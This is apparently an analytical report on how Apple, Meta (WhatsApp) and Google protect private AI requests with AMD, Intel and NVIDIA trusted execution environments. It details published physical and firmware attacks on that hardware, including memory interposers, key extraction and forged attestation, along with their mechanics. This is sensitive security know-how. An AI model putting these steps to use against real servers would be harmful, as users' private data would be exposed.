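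In Apple's service on Google Cloud, Intel and NVIDIA handle readable data and Apple approves the software, so any of the three companies could expose Ana's request. The risk of exposure is about 3%. Apple's rule of two roots is meant to ensure that evidence about a server can be forged only if two vendors fail together. The rule lowers the risk of forgery to about 0.01% but doesn't reduce the risk of exposure.

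In WhatsApp's design, AMD or NVIDIA could betray users without help from another company. If each company has an independent 1% chance of acting dishonestly, the risk from these two is 1.99%. Possible collusion between Meta and Cloudflare raises the total to 2.00%. If one company ran everything, the risk would be 1%, so with equal probabilities, separating the roles doubles the risk.

But equal probabilities are hard to defend. An operator controls the network, receives the legal demands and may profit from the data. A chip maker sells to thousands of customers and could lose many of them if anyone discovered a backdoor. Suppose the operator's chance stays at 1% and each chip maker's is 0.1%. WhatsApp's total then falls to about 0.2%, a fifth of the single company's. Roughly speaking, handing the hardware to two outside suppliers pays off if each is less than half as likely as the operator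 to expose the data. (All these figures leave out the manufacturers and anything Meta might do openly in its log.)

That condition seems likely to hold for deliberate betrayal. It seems less likely to hold for accidental flaws, because an honest chip maker can still ship a faulty chip, and researchers have already extracted signing secrets from AMD processors. The case for separation is therefore much stronger as a defense against a dishonest operator than against bad engineering.

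### When the failures are not independent

Multiplying p1 by p2 is valid only if one failure makes the other no more likely. Suppose half of each company's 1% comes from a cause that would strike both at once. Write c for the chance of that shared cause, and q1 and q2 for the chance that each company fails for its own reasons when the shared cause is absent. The risk that both fail is now

c + (1 - c) × q1 × q2

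If the shared cause has a probability c of 0.5%, and each company's separate probability of failure q is also about 0.5%, the chance that both companies fail is about 0.5%. Each company still has about a 1% chance of failing, but the chance that both fail is fifty times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their individual chances. If the shared cause accounted for all of the 1%, the second company would add no protection.

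Certificates from two different vendors are poor protection if one technique can defeat both chips, and the vendors have possible points of failure in common. TSMC makes chips for both AMD and NVIDIA. Intel and AMD use similar memory encryption, and Trail of Bits notes that researchers have published physical attacks on both companies' systems.

Meta is supposed to need AMD's cooperation to fake a server in secret, but a signing key that someone has already extracted from an AMD chip would let Meta do it without AMD's help. AMD's 1% chance of failure then becomes a certainty, so the combined risk goes from 0.01% back up to Meta's own 1%, unless the phone refuses keys from chips that Meta never enrolled.

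The blogger deeglaze makes a similar point about cloud providers in *Move fast, make shit*. A provider needs only one machine whose secrets have leaked to target a chosen customer, because it decides which machine runs each job. This is a serious objection to renting an ordinary confidential virtual machine. It applies less directly to WhatsApp and Private Cloud Compute, which try to choose servers without knowing who sent the request. An operator that didn't care whose messages it got could still collect whatever reached the compromised machine.

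### Legal compulsion

A government that wants Ana's past requests should find little in any of these services, because the servers are designed not to keep requests. To get her future requests, it would have to make somebody change the system.

NCC Group's report for Google considers whether Google and a relay firm, Cloudflare or Fastly, could combine what they know to link a request to its sender. The relay firm can see where a request comes from but can't read it, while Google could read the request but doesn't see the address. The reviewers thought a court order was the most likely reason for the two to cooperate. They rated this risk below timing attacks, which need no partner. Google plans to let outsiders verify the server software, and the reviewers expected this to make even court-ordered cooperation detectable.

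It would be easier to read requests without knowing who sent them. An order to Google alone would be enough for Private AI Compute as reviewed in 2025, as would an order to Apple alone for servers that run on Apple's own silicon, since Apple could certify a false server or approve altered software. Courts may be less willing to compel a company to do that than to hand over existing records, but the user would be relying more on the law and the company's willingness to contest the order than on the hardware.

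If a government ordered Google to hand over data from Apple's service on Google Cloud, it should get only encrypted traffic, because Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple also keeps its own ledger of the Google hardware it uses instead of relying on Google's attestation. This would make it harder to add another machine unnoticed. A government would do better to serve its order on Apple. Whether Apple could comply in secret depends on whether phones check Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures themselves.

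On paper, a government seeking a user's messages would need help from more companies under WhatsApp's design than under the others. It could order Meta to help, but Meta couldn't sign for AMD. It could also order AMD to help. InfoQ's *Private AI Compute Enables Google Inference with Hardware Isolation* quotes a commenter who worries that the TEE's manufacturer holds the keys and could share access "if compelled or willing." The concern is realistic, because AMD keeps a copy of each chip's secret. But AMD doesn't have the messages, and Ana's phone also encrypts them to Meta's gateway, so the government would need Meta's cooperation as well.

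Two court orders are harder to get than one, but two 1% risks combine into a 0.01% risk only if they are independent. Apple, Google, Meta, AMD, Intel, NVIDIA, Cloudflare and Fastly are all American, so a US court that can compel one of them can probably compel its partner in the same case. Involving a second company still adds lawyers who might object and employees who would know about the order. It may help more against a foreign government that has influence over only one of the companies.

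A secrecy order can stop a company from talking about altered software, but it can't remove a public log entry that researchers have already copied. This helps WhatsApp's users only if the entry is published, and Cloudflare could receive an order to sign it and keep it private.

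## What can an attacker with physical access do to AMD, Intel and NVIDIA protections?

An attacker who can open a server and reach its memory modules may be able to read protected data or forge attestation reports with equipment that costs between $10 and about $1,000. Researchers have published at least five such attacks since December 2024. The newest, from September 2026, works on Intel and AMD servers with current memory. All five exploit gaps in how these processors protect data once it leaves the chip.

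### What the memory encryption leaves out

The processor encrypts data in small blocks on the way to the memory modules. The result depends on three things:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)

Including the address makes identical data encrypt differently at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes with time, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

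Suppose a virtual machine stores the answer to a yes-or-no question at address 5000 and changes it twice. With made-up, shortened ciphertexts, the memory module would hold:

| Time | Address | Data | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 5000 | YES | 7C41 |
| 10:01 | 5000 | NO | D90E |
| 10:02 | 5000 | YES | 7C41 |
| 10:02 | 6000 | YES | 2BF8 |

Someone watching the module can't decrypt 7C41, but the blocks from 10:00 and 10:02 are identical, so the observer knows that the answer changed and then changed back. An observer who knows the answer at 10:00, perhaps because they sent the request that produced it, also knows the answer at 10:02. With enough known examples, the observer can build a dictionary that matches encrypted blocks at that address to their contents.

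A dictionary is of little use against Ana's messages, because a 16-byte stretch of ordinary text has so many possible values that the observer will rarely have seen the same one at the same address before. The dictionary works much better on data with few possible values, and cryptographic programs handle a lot of such data while signing.

In the same example, an attacker can replay old contents. At 10:01 the answer is NO. If the attacker puts 7C41 back into the module, the processor decrypts it to YES without an error, because the key and the address are both right. The processor keeps no record that would show the block is out of date, so the protection lacks a guarantee called freshness.

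Intel's SGX for ordinary PCs used to resist these attacks because it varied the encryption at every write. Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the server version dropped this protection to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. A large language model would not fit in 512 megabytes, so AI services can't simply return to the old design.

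### Five attacks

| Attack | Memory | Processors | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Modules with a rewritable identification chip | AMD with SEV-SNP | About $10 | Access to protected memory, false attestation |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | 3rd Gen Intel Xeon with SGX, AMD with SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Reading and writing of SGX memory, false attestation on AMD |
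| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | 3rd Gen Intel Xeon with SGX | About $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | 5th Gen Intel Xeon with SGX and TDX, AMD Zen 5 with SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel's certification key for a machine, signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Intel with TDX or SGX, AMD with SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | Plaintext from a TDX virtual machine, false TDX attestation |

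DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory, and current servers use DDR5.

BadRAM and Battering RAM both give one memory cell two addresses. BadRAM alters the small chip that reports a memory module's size, so that the module appears to have double its real capacity, as *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) recounts. The processor then uses extra addresses that lead to cells that already have one. An attacker can reach a protected page through its second address, which bypasses AMD's table of page owners. SecurityWeek describes the result as a full compromise of SEV-SNP.

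AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* says that an administrator with full software control could carry out BadRAM without physical access if the server has a non-compliant memory module. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and added a start-up check for duplicate addresses, which Intel's servers already had.

Battering RAM gets past that check because its interposer passes traffic through normally while the server starts, and creates the duplicate addresses only afterwards. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of this work took place, says the interposer costs less than 50 euros. The attacker can then copy encrypted data from one region of memory to another, or restore old data. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, this let the researchers read and write SGX memory in plain text and falsify attestation on AMD. The method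 works only on DDR4, so Milan is the only generation of AMD's SEV-SNP processors it affects. Later generations use DDR5.

WireTap passively records encrypted traffic on the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory. Its developers used it to extract a secret attestation key from an SGX machine in fully trusted status, SecurityWeek reports. The extraction took under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by a practitioner who works on a blockchain that uses TEEs. With the key, the researchers forged an attestation, joined the test network of a blockchain called Secret Network and received the secret seed that its members share.

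### How TEE.fail recovers a key

TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025 as part of the same line of research, extended this method to DDR5 and Intel TDX. Earlier work had estimated that a setup for watching memory traffic would cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment and consider it within reach of hobbyists. Estimates of how long the attack takes range from three minutes in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) to about 15 minutes in the forum post.

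The attack required a modified operating system as well as physical access. An Intel server needs at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels between them, to turn on TDX or SGX. The researchers could watch only one channel, so they made the operating system route the data they wanted through it. They also forced the data out of the processor's internal cache, where the interposer couldn't see it, and controlled the protected program's execution closely enough to know which step they were watching.

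Their target was the Provisioning Certification Enclave, an Intel program that runs inside SGX. It certifies the key that the Quoting Enclave uses to sign TDX reports, so its own key sits one level higher in the chain. To make a signature, the program chooses a secret random number, k, and multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by it. To do this quickly, it prepares a small table of multiples, splits k into short pieces and looks up the entry for each piece. With four-bit pieces, for example, the table has 16 entries.

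The observer records the ciphertext of each entry while the program fills the table. When the program later uses an entry, the observer matches its ciphertext with the recorded ones. Each match reveals one piece of k. The private key, d, then follows from the signature's two public numbers, r and s, and the hash of the signed message, h:

d = (s × k - h) / r (mod n)

Here n is a published constant, and "mod n" means the arithmetic wraps around at n. The researchers recovered the key by watching only one signing operation. The attack did not depend on a bug in Intel's program, and the machine had all of Intel's updates.

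AMD's attestation key is harder to reach this way because AMD signs inside the Secure Processor, whereas Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory. On an AMD Zen 5 server, Chuang and colleagues instead extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential virtual machine. The processor supports ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading memory even in encrypted form but doesn't stop someone watching the memory bus.

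### Why one key is enough

A stolen key lets an attacker pass off a laptop as a protected server, because a phone can check only that the right key made the signature. An attacker could buy a used Xeon server and extract its certification key at home. The laptop would then generate its own attestation key and certify it with the stolen certification key. Intel's certificate for the stolen key is genuine, and the forged report shows the latest security patch level. TEE.fail demonstrates this with a signed TDX report that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level despite its nonsensical measurements.

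The forged report still reveals which processor the key came from, because Intel's certificate contains that processor's identifier. Intel can revoke the certificate once it knows about the theft, and a list of the operator's own chips would let phones refuse the forged report immediately. Without such a list, the attacker can use a processor located anywhere. The forum post describes running Google's published firmware at home and getting a TDX attestation that looks as if it came from Google's data centers. Wombatech (2025) quotes Daniel Genkin, who worked on both WireTap and TEE.fail, as saying, "We don't know where the hardware is."

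A stolen key can also expose far more requests than an interposer that reads one server's memory. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 servers that share requests evenly, one tapped server receives 0.1% of them. One stolen key could sign for 1,000 fake servers, which would receive half of the requests if the load balancer treated them like the real ones. Getting fake servers into the rotation would be hard for an outsider but not for a dishonest operator.

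### NVIDIA's attestation

TEE.fail passed off one computer's GPU attestation as another's, without breaking an NVIDIA chip. NVIDIA's signature was genuine, but the machine that presented it was running the workload without TEE protection.

This worked because an NVIDIA report describes a GPU but doesn't prove which processor is using it. The protected virtual machine is supposed to make that connection. Once the researchers could forge the TDX report, they could use unprotected software instead and have it pass along any GPU report they chose. They demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running programs inside TDX. One was a front end for a language model, similar to the services that Apple and Meta run.

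WhatsApp's design relies on the predictor to check its own GPU. If someone forged the predictor's AMD report, users could not rely on that check, because the program that performs it might be missing. None of the five attacks reads the H100's own memory, which is inside the same package as the GPU, whereas these interposers fit into the slots for ordinary memory modules.

### Attacking current servers by discarding writes

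*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from three universities and Google, describes an interposer that makes the memory module discard selected writes without the processor noticing. In the yes-or-no example, the processor would write NO at 10:01, the module would discard the write, and the processor would later read the old value, YES. The interposer runs at full DDR5 speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow down the memory to suit its second-hand equipment, which made the tampering easier to notice.

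A DDRop attacker needs to visit the server once, for a few minutes, and to control its hypervisor and low-level firmware. The rest of the attack runs in software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Earlier attacks could only read from such a system.

On TDX, DDRop targets the tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can access. When Intel's trusted firmware sets up a new table, it first fills the page with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so entries that the attacker prepared earlier remain in the table. The attacker's own virtual machine can then access any address in the server's memory.

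In one demonstration, the researchers used this to turn on another virtual machine's debug mode. The victim's memory uses a different key, so they couldn't choose the value they wrote, but the random result had a 50% chance of setting the right bit. Once that bit was set, the hypervisor could copy the victim's memory in plain text. They then restored the original data, and the victim's attestation showed nothing unusual.

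The other demonstration matters more for attestation. The researchers launched a virtual machine with software of their choice and overwrote its launch measurement with a legitimate program's. The Intel processor then signed the false measurement. Checking the processor's identity would not expose the fraud because this server, unlike the laptop with a stolen key, is a genuine TDX machine and may be in the operator's own data center.

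Intel's recent Xeon processors offer a stronger memory mode called cryptographic integrity. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would block the debug attack. It would not block the forged measurement, because there the attacker's virtual machine tampers only with data under its own key. They report that DDRop can also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD, but they describe forged attestation only for TDX.

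### Intel's and AMD's replies

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the attacks work. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. It gave the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its reply to a report of an attack through access to the motherboard. Intel also kept its position that physical attacks are out of scope. Its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three affected processor families that use DDR5: 4th Gen Xeon Scalable, 5th Gen Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6.

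A software update would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the memory encryption through microcode, and they expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. AMD announced tamper-resistant chips in November 2026 (press release published by TechPowerUp as *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*), but they are part of its Versal line, not the EPYC processors that Meta and Google use.

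There is a reasonable case for leaving physical security to the data center. The forum post describes Google's sites as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. Installing an interposer there would involve several people, any of whom might reveal it. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before joining Apple in 2025. She argues that the technology's real purpose is to make it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data. In her view, no cloud company would order its staff to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could destroy the business.

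That argument is weaker for a service such as WhatsApp's Private Processing, which promises to keep data from its own operator. Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, even though many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. DDRop requires brief physical access, which De Meulemeester and colleagues say an attacker might get through technicians with access to the racks, tampering during delivery or legal orders, among other ways.

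### Which services use affected hardware

All three companies use processor families that these attacks affect, but the exact processor generation isn't clear for any of them.

| Service | Protected processor | What is known of the generation | Attacks that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Private Processing | AMD EPYC with SEV-SNP | GPU: H100 (Hopper). Processor: unclear | Battering RAM on Milan; DDRop and TEE.fail's method on DDR5 models |
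| Google's frontend servers for Private AI Compute | AMD with SEV-SNP | Unclear | The same as for Meta |
| Apple's servers in Google Cloud | Intel with TDX | GPU: Blackwell. Processor: 4th Gen Xeon or later, because older ones lack TDX | TEE.fail and DDRop |

The uncertainty makes limited difference because physical attacks affect both older and newer processors. If Meta or Google still uses Milan, those processors are vulnerable to Battering RAM and to the software attack that extracts Milan's signing secrets. Newer AMD processors are not vulnerable to Battering RAM, but they are vulnerable to DDRop. Intel's list for TEE.fail includes the family of every Xeon with TDX.

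For WhatsApp, the danger comes mainly from someone inside Meta. The phone doesn't check the host's software, so an insider could replace that software without affecting the attestation and then add an interposer. Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from an AMD virtual machine, and servers use keys of this general kind to prove their identity on encrypted connections. Each of Meta's attestation reports contains a fresh random number, which should stop anyone from reusing an old report with a stolen key.

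Attestation may not stop a relay, in which the attacker obtains a new report from the genuine server for each conversation. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation to an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that none of them prevented relays, and names Private Processing among the affected systems. A phone could verify a legitimate server but encrypt its data to a compromised one. An outsider would also have to get past the gateway's encryption.

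In the 2025 design, Google's phones relied on Google to check the AMD report internally, so a forged report would help only an attacker who could already present it inside Google's network. An interposer on a frontend server could still expose requests while the server handled them, and might also expose the server's credentials, which the attacker could try to use until they expired.

Apple's arrangement in Google's data centers has an advantage because it requires two roots of trust, which should defeat a key stolen from another Xeon. Both DDR5 attacks also require control of the host's software, which Apple attests and closes to administrators. An attacker would have to visit the rack and break into the approved host software while it was running. The interposer itself would not appear in any measurement, because it changes no software.

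## What can the server's operator do through software and firmware flaws?

An administrator who controls a server's host software can break AMD's SEV-SNP protection without opening the case. Researchers have published at least ten ways to do this since 2024, the latest two in November 2026. Some let the host read a virtual machine's memory, and others let it forge the attestation report that a phone relies on. AMD has released updates for most of these flaws, unlike the physical attacks, because it designed SEV-SNP to stop an attacker who controls the host. But an update protects Ana from a dishonest operator only once her phone refuses servers that lack it.

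AMD numbers its processor designs from Zen 1 to Zen 5, and SEV-SNP arrived with Zen 3, the Milan generation. These are the main results:

| Attack | Published | Processors with SEV-SNP | What the researchers showed | AMD's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | 2024 | Zen 3 | Undoing a virtual machine's recent writes to memory | Microcode |
| EntrySign | February 2025 | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Loading microcode that AMD did not write | Firmware, from December 2024 |
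| Heracles | October 2025 | SEV-SNP in general | Leaking data by moving encrypted pages | Mitigations, 2025 |
| RMPocalypse | October 2025 | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | False attestation, debug access, code injection | Firmware |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | A stolen signing key, logins without a password | Microcode, July 2025 |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Reading and writing memory, false attestation | Firmware, from December 2025 |
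| Skyfall | November 2026 | EPYC server chips | Reading a virtual machine's saved registers | Microcode, August 2026 |
| Mior | November 2026 | Zen 5, possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Reading and writing memory, false attestation | Firmware, August 2026 |

### Microcode signing

An AMD processor accepts new microcode only if AMD has signed it. The signature covers a short digest of the file, so the check is sound only if nobody can make a second file with the same digest. Openwall (2025) traces the EntrySign flaw to AMD's use of CMAC to compute the digest. CMAC detects tampering by people who don't have its key, but someone with the key can construct a different file that gives the same result. Every processor needs the key to do the check, so an attacker who extracts it from one chip can make unapproved microcode pass.

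Google's researchers reported the flaw on September 25, 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), and AMD rated it 7.2 out of 10 for severity. An attacker needs administrator rights on the machine, which the operator always has. Malicious microcode is dangerous because the processor uses microcode to run the protected virtual machine's instructions.

Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that the complete fix requires a new BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, from the server's manufacturer. The operating system's update package contains new firmware for the AMD Secure Processor, but installing only this package leaves the server vulnerable. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* notes that the new firmware only supports attestation of repaired systems and does not repair the signature check.

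### The table of page owners

SEV-SNP's Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each memory page, is too large to keep on the chip, so AMD uses some of its entries to protect the rest. This works only once the table exists, because at start-up there are no entries to protect it.

The Secure Processor therefore sets up two temporary barriers while it writes the table's first entries, one at the main processor cores and one at the memory controller. Schlüter and Shinde (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, found that the main cores could still write to the table during this period. One corrupted entry was enough to defeat SEV-SNP. Schlüter and Shinde turned on debugging for a virtual machine that prohibited it, faked its attestation, injected code and restored old register contents. They told AMD on February 3, 2025, and AMD published its bulletin on October 13, according to Thomas-Krenn's *Safety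 instructions for AMD-SB-3020*.

AMD's fix closed that gap, but researchers soon found other ways to interfere with the setup. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (*FABRICKED*) attacked the Infinity Fabric, the network inside the chip that carries data between the cores, the memory and other devices. They changed its routes so that the Secure Processor finished its setup without properly initializing the table. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (*BREAKFAST*) changed the addresses of internal devices, such as the power management unit, and made the Secure Processor write values that the attacker controlled.

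The Mior attack sends the Secure Processor's writes to a graphics card instead of main memory. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team used a card because they think the Secure Processor reads the values back to check them, and a card can return those values. Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table remained uninitialized. The hypervisor could then rewrite the table's protections, switch on debugging and use the Secure Processor's own debug commands to read the virtual machine's memory. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts.

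In a second test, the team copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious virtual machine. The Secure Processor then signed reports that described the harmless software, so a phone would accept them.

XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own page, calls the attack software-only. It requires control of the BIOS and a plug-in device such as a graphics card, but AI servers already contain such cards, and AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted. The team demonstrated the attack on one Zen 5 model and could not test older models. AMD lists Secure Processor firmware dated August 12 for Mior, but it planned to give server makers the corresponding platform firmware only in December, so some servers may still lack their manufacturer's update.

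These attacks exploit the same design weakness. AMD treats the host's firmware as untrusted but lets it configure the routes that the Secure Processor's own writes depend on. If AMD fails to lock even one setting that matters, an attacker can use it. After this many attacks on the same start-up step, another would not be surprising.

### Processor features that a host can misuse

A processor keeps recent changes in its cache before writing them to memory. CacheWarp let a malicious hypervisor discard selected changes, so a program kept using the old values. If a login program had just replaced YES with NO, it could read YES again. DDRop has much the same effect but requires a circuit board on the memory bus, while CacheWarp needed only software. AMD repaired Zen 3 with microcode and fixed the problem in Zen 4.

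StackWarp exploits hyperthreading, in which one physical core runs two programs at once. A program keeps temporary values in a list called the stack, and a register called the stack pointer marks the current end of the list. Suppose Ana's virtual machine stores two 8-byte values, which should move the pointer by 16 bytes. As it does so, the hypervisor, running on the other half of the core, flips an undocumented setting. The values go into memory, but the pointer stays where it was. When the hypervisor flips the setting back, the processor moves the pointer by the missing 16 bytes, whatever the virtual machine is doing by then.

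The program may now read the wrong value or return to the wrong place in its code. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues could shift the pointer by up to 640 bytes, and they didn't need to read encrypted memory to exploit this. They made a cryptographic library produce one faulty signature and calculated its private key from the error. They also logged in over SSH, the usual system for remote access, without the password, and ran their own code in the virtual machine's kernel.

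AMD gave StackWarp a low severity score, 3.2 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs administrator privileges. That reasoning makes sense for an ordinary server, where an administrator can already read everything, but the score badly understates the problem for a service that promises to keep its administrators out.

Skyfall leaks data instead of altering it. A hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start after the processor has loaded part of the machine's saved state into its cache. The processor skips its usual cleanup, and the hypervisor exploits a timing flaw to read what remains. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered a disk-encryption key this way, The Hacker News reports, but they had modified the test machine to pause while the key was in its registers. A real attacker would have to advance the machine in small steps until the key reached the registers,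 which the team says is possible with an existing technique. *SKYFALL* attributes the leak partly to gaps in AMD's earlier fixes for the same family of timing flaws.

### Leaks through moved pages

On AMD's older processors, the hypervisor can read a virtual machine's encrypted memory but can't decrypt it. In the yes-or-no example, YES appeared as 7C41 at address 5000 and as 2BF8 at address 6000. An observer who had learned only that 7C41 meant YES at address 5000 couldn't recognize YES at address 6000.

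SEV-SNP has commands that let the hypervisor move encrypted pages, for instance to free up a block of memory. The processor re-encrypts each page for its new address, and the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If the hypervisor moves the page from 6000 to 5000, YES appears as 7C41 and the observer recognizes it. *Heracles*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, shows how a hypervisor can use this behavior to test guesses about a virtual machine's data.

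Page moves can also leak information about the tokens, or pieces of text, processed by certain language models that skip part of their calculations. Some values occur far more often than others, and an attacker can find the common ones by comparing many encrypted blocks at the same address.

AMD released mitigations for these attacks in 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). Ciphertext hiding on AMD's newer processors also blocks this route, but not the others, because Mior worked with it turned on.

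### What updates leave to software authors

AMD does not promise to repair every leak. Meta's white paper cites Prime and Probe, which AMD considers outside SEV-SNP's scope. In this technique, an attacker fills part of the shared cache with its own data, lets the victim run and then measures how long that data takes to reload. Slow loading shows that the victim used that part of the cache, and this may reveal which table entry the victim looked up.

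Programmers can prevent these leaks by writing code that reads the same addresses and takes the same steps whatever the secret is. Good cryptographic libraries do this for keys, but it is much harder to do in all the software that handles Ana's messages. Software that converts text into tokens, for example, normally looks up pieces of the text in a table, so its memory accesses depend on what she wrote. Meta says that compensating controls and suitable software design can address these leaks, but a valid attestation report doesn't show whether the approved software is free of them.

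Some other leaks have defenses that must be turned on. A hypervisor that could read a processor's performance counters recovered a 4,096-bit signing key in under eight minutes. AMD now offers a way to hide a virtual machine's counters from the host. Another attack, PowerHooK, extracts parts of an encryption key by reading the chip's power consumption. AMD regards it as a new way to exploit known weaknesses and points to a supported configuration option. A dishonest operator will leave these defenses off unless the phone requires them.

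### Intel TDX and NVIDIA Confidential Computing

Intel's TDX prevents the hypervisor from reading or writing encrypted memory, whereas SEV-SNP without ciphertext hiding prevents only writing, as Wilke explains in a dissertation on memory encryption. Comparing ciphertexts, as Heracles does, is therefore not straightforward on TDX.

But TDX still lets the hypervisor manage the machine. In *Heckler*, Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) attacked both TDX and SEV-SNP with interrupts, signals that make a processor pause one program and run other code, called a handler. Some handlers change values that the paused program will use when it resumes. By sending an interrupt at the right moment, a hypervisor could break the confidentiality and integrity of a protected machine. Zhang and colleagues say that vendors have since mitigated such attacks.

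DDRop's attack on newly created TDX tables resembles the attacks on AMD's start-up step, but it requires a memory interposer. None of AMD's routing flaws applies directly to Intel's chips, because they use a different internal network and record page ownership differently.

A flaw in the processor's TEE can also undo the GPU's protection. WhatsApp's predictor holds Ana's messages in readable form before the driver encrypts them for the H100, and it also holds a key to that encrypted channel. A host that can read the predictor's memory can therefore read her messages without exploiting a flaw in NVIDIA's hardware.

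Fixes for GPU firmware can reach WhatsApp's users faster than fixes for AMD's chips. Meta releases new base software for its virtual machines every week. If NVIDIA fixed a flaw, Meta could remove the old firmware from the predictor's list of accepted versions and let the earlier release of the base software expire, without changing the app.

### From the patch to the phone

A firmware update raises the chip's patch level, which WhatsApp has checked against AMD's certificate since Trail of Bits' review. The last step is for the phone to refuse the old level. StackWarp shows how long this can take. The dates come from AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* and from Zhang and colleagues, except the last, which assumes an app developer that waited for AMD to publish the required patch levels:

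| Date | Event | Who is protected afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| March 24, 2025 | Researchers report the flaw to AMD | Nobody |
| July 14, 2025 | AMD releases microcode | Users of honest operators that install it |
| January 15, 2026 | AMD and the researchers publish the flaw | The same users |
| February 27, 2026 | AMD publishes the patch levels to require | The same users |
| Late May 2026 | The new minimum reaches the last phones | Users of dishonest operators too |

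The last row also uses Bakos Lang and colleagues' estimate that a change to WhatsApp's requirements can take three months to reach users. If the operator was honest and prompt, the exposure lasted 112 days after the report. A dishonest operator could have extended it to 14 months, including more than four after the attack became public, by keeping one server on the old microcode and presenting its correct but outdated patch level to phones that still accepted it.

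A developer could have raised the minimum microcode version sooner. AMD gave customers the new microcode six months before publication, and Meta says its vendors keep it informed about new vulnerabilities. If WhatsApp had raised its minimum in July 2025, the last phones would have had it by October. WhatsApp would have needed to update its own servers first, though, because phones would otherwise have refused those too. Google set the minimum centrally in its 2025 design, so it could have enforced the new level almost immediately.

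The patch level doesn't always show whether a flaw is fully fixed. AMD's *IOMMU Write Buffer Vulnerability* describes a flaw whose fix requires an operating system update as well as new firmware. AMD lists a separate mitigation bit for it alongside the minimum patch level. A phone that compared only version numbers might accept a server that has the new firmware but not the operating system update.

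### When a patch level no longer helps

A minimum patch level does not protect against an operator who has extracted a Milan processor's signing secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes the extraction. The secret consists of 256 fuses, each a 0 or a 1. AMD prevents later software from reading the fuses but not from writing to them. Writing can turn a 0 into a 1 but does not change an existing 1.

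The attacker loads old, vulnerable firmware, writes to one fuse and restarts the server. The signing key changes if that fuse was a 0 and stays the same if it was a 1. Repeating this for all 256 fuses gives the attacker a full copy of the chip's secret, though it overwrites the original. At five minutes per restart, this would take about 21 hours.

The researchers reported this on April 8, 2026. AMD replied three weeks later that no action was necessary, since the attacker first has to exploit an older flaw that AMD had already disclosed. That is true but not very reassuring, because an operator can put the old firmware back on its own server. AMD created versioned signing keys to protect users against such rollbacks.

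Restricting phones to chips that the operator has enrolled wouldn't prevent this attack either, because the operator could extract the secret from one of its own enrolled chips. Phones could prevent it by rejecting all Milan chips, which they could recognize from AMD's certificate, but that would be a drastic step for an operator with many Milan servers.

### What the services add

According to its white paper, Meta monitors its hosts for signs of tampering by recording new processes, kernel module changes, attached devices' activity, network connections and remote logins. This could well catch a single dishonest administrator, who would have to modify the BIOS and restart a server to carry out Mior. However, the attacker may already control the monitored machine, and a careful attacker might falsify its records. Meta also reviews the records itself, so they don't protect users if the company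 as a whole is dishonest.

Google isolates its services from one another. An attacker who broke AMD's SEV-SNP on one frontend server could read the requests there but couldn't copy the long-lived private key, which stays in Keystore. The isolation protects requests less well, because they pass through several servers that all rely on SEV-SNP, and one flaw could work on each of them. The TPU servers use a different design, and AMD's flaws don't apply to them.

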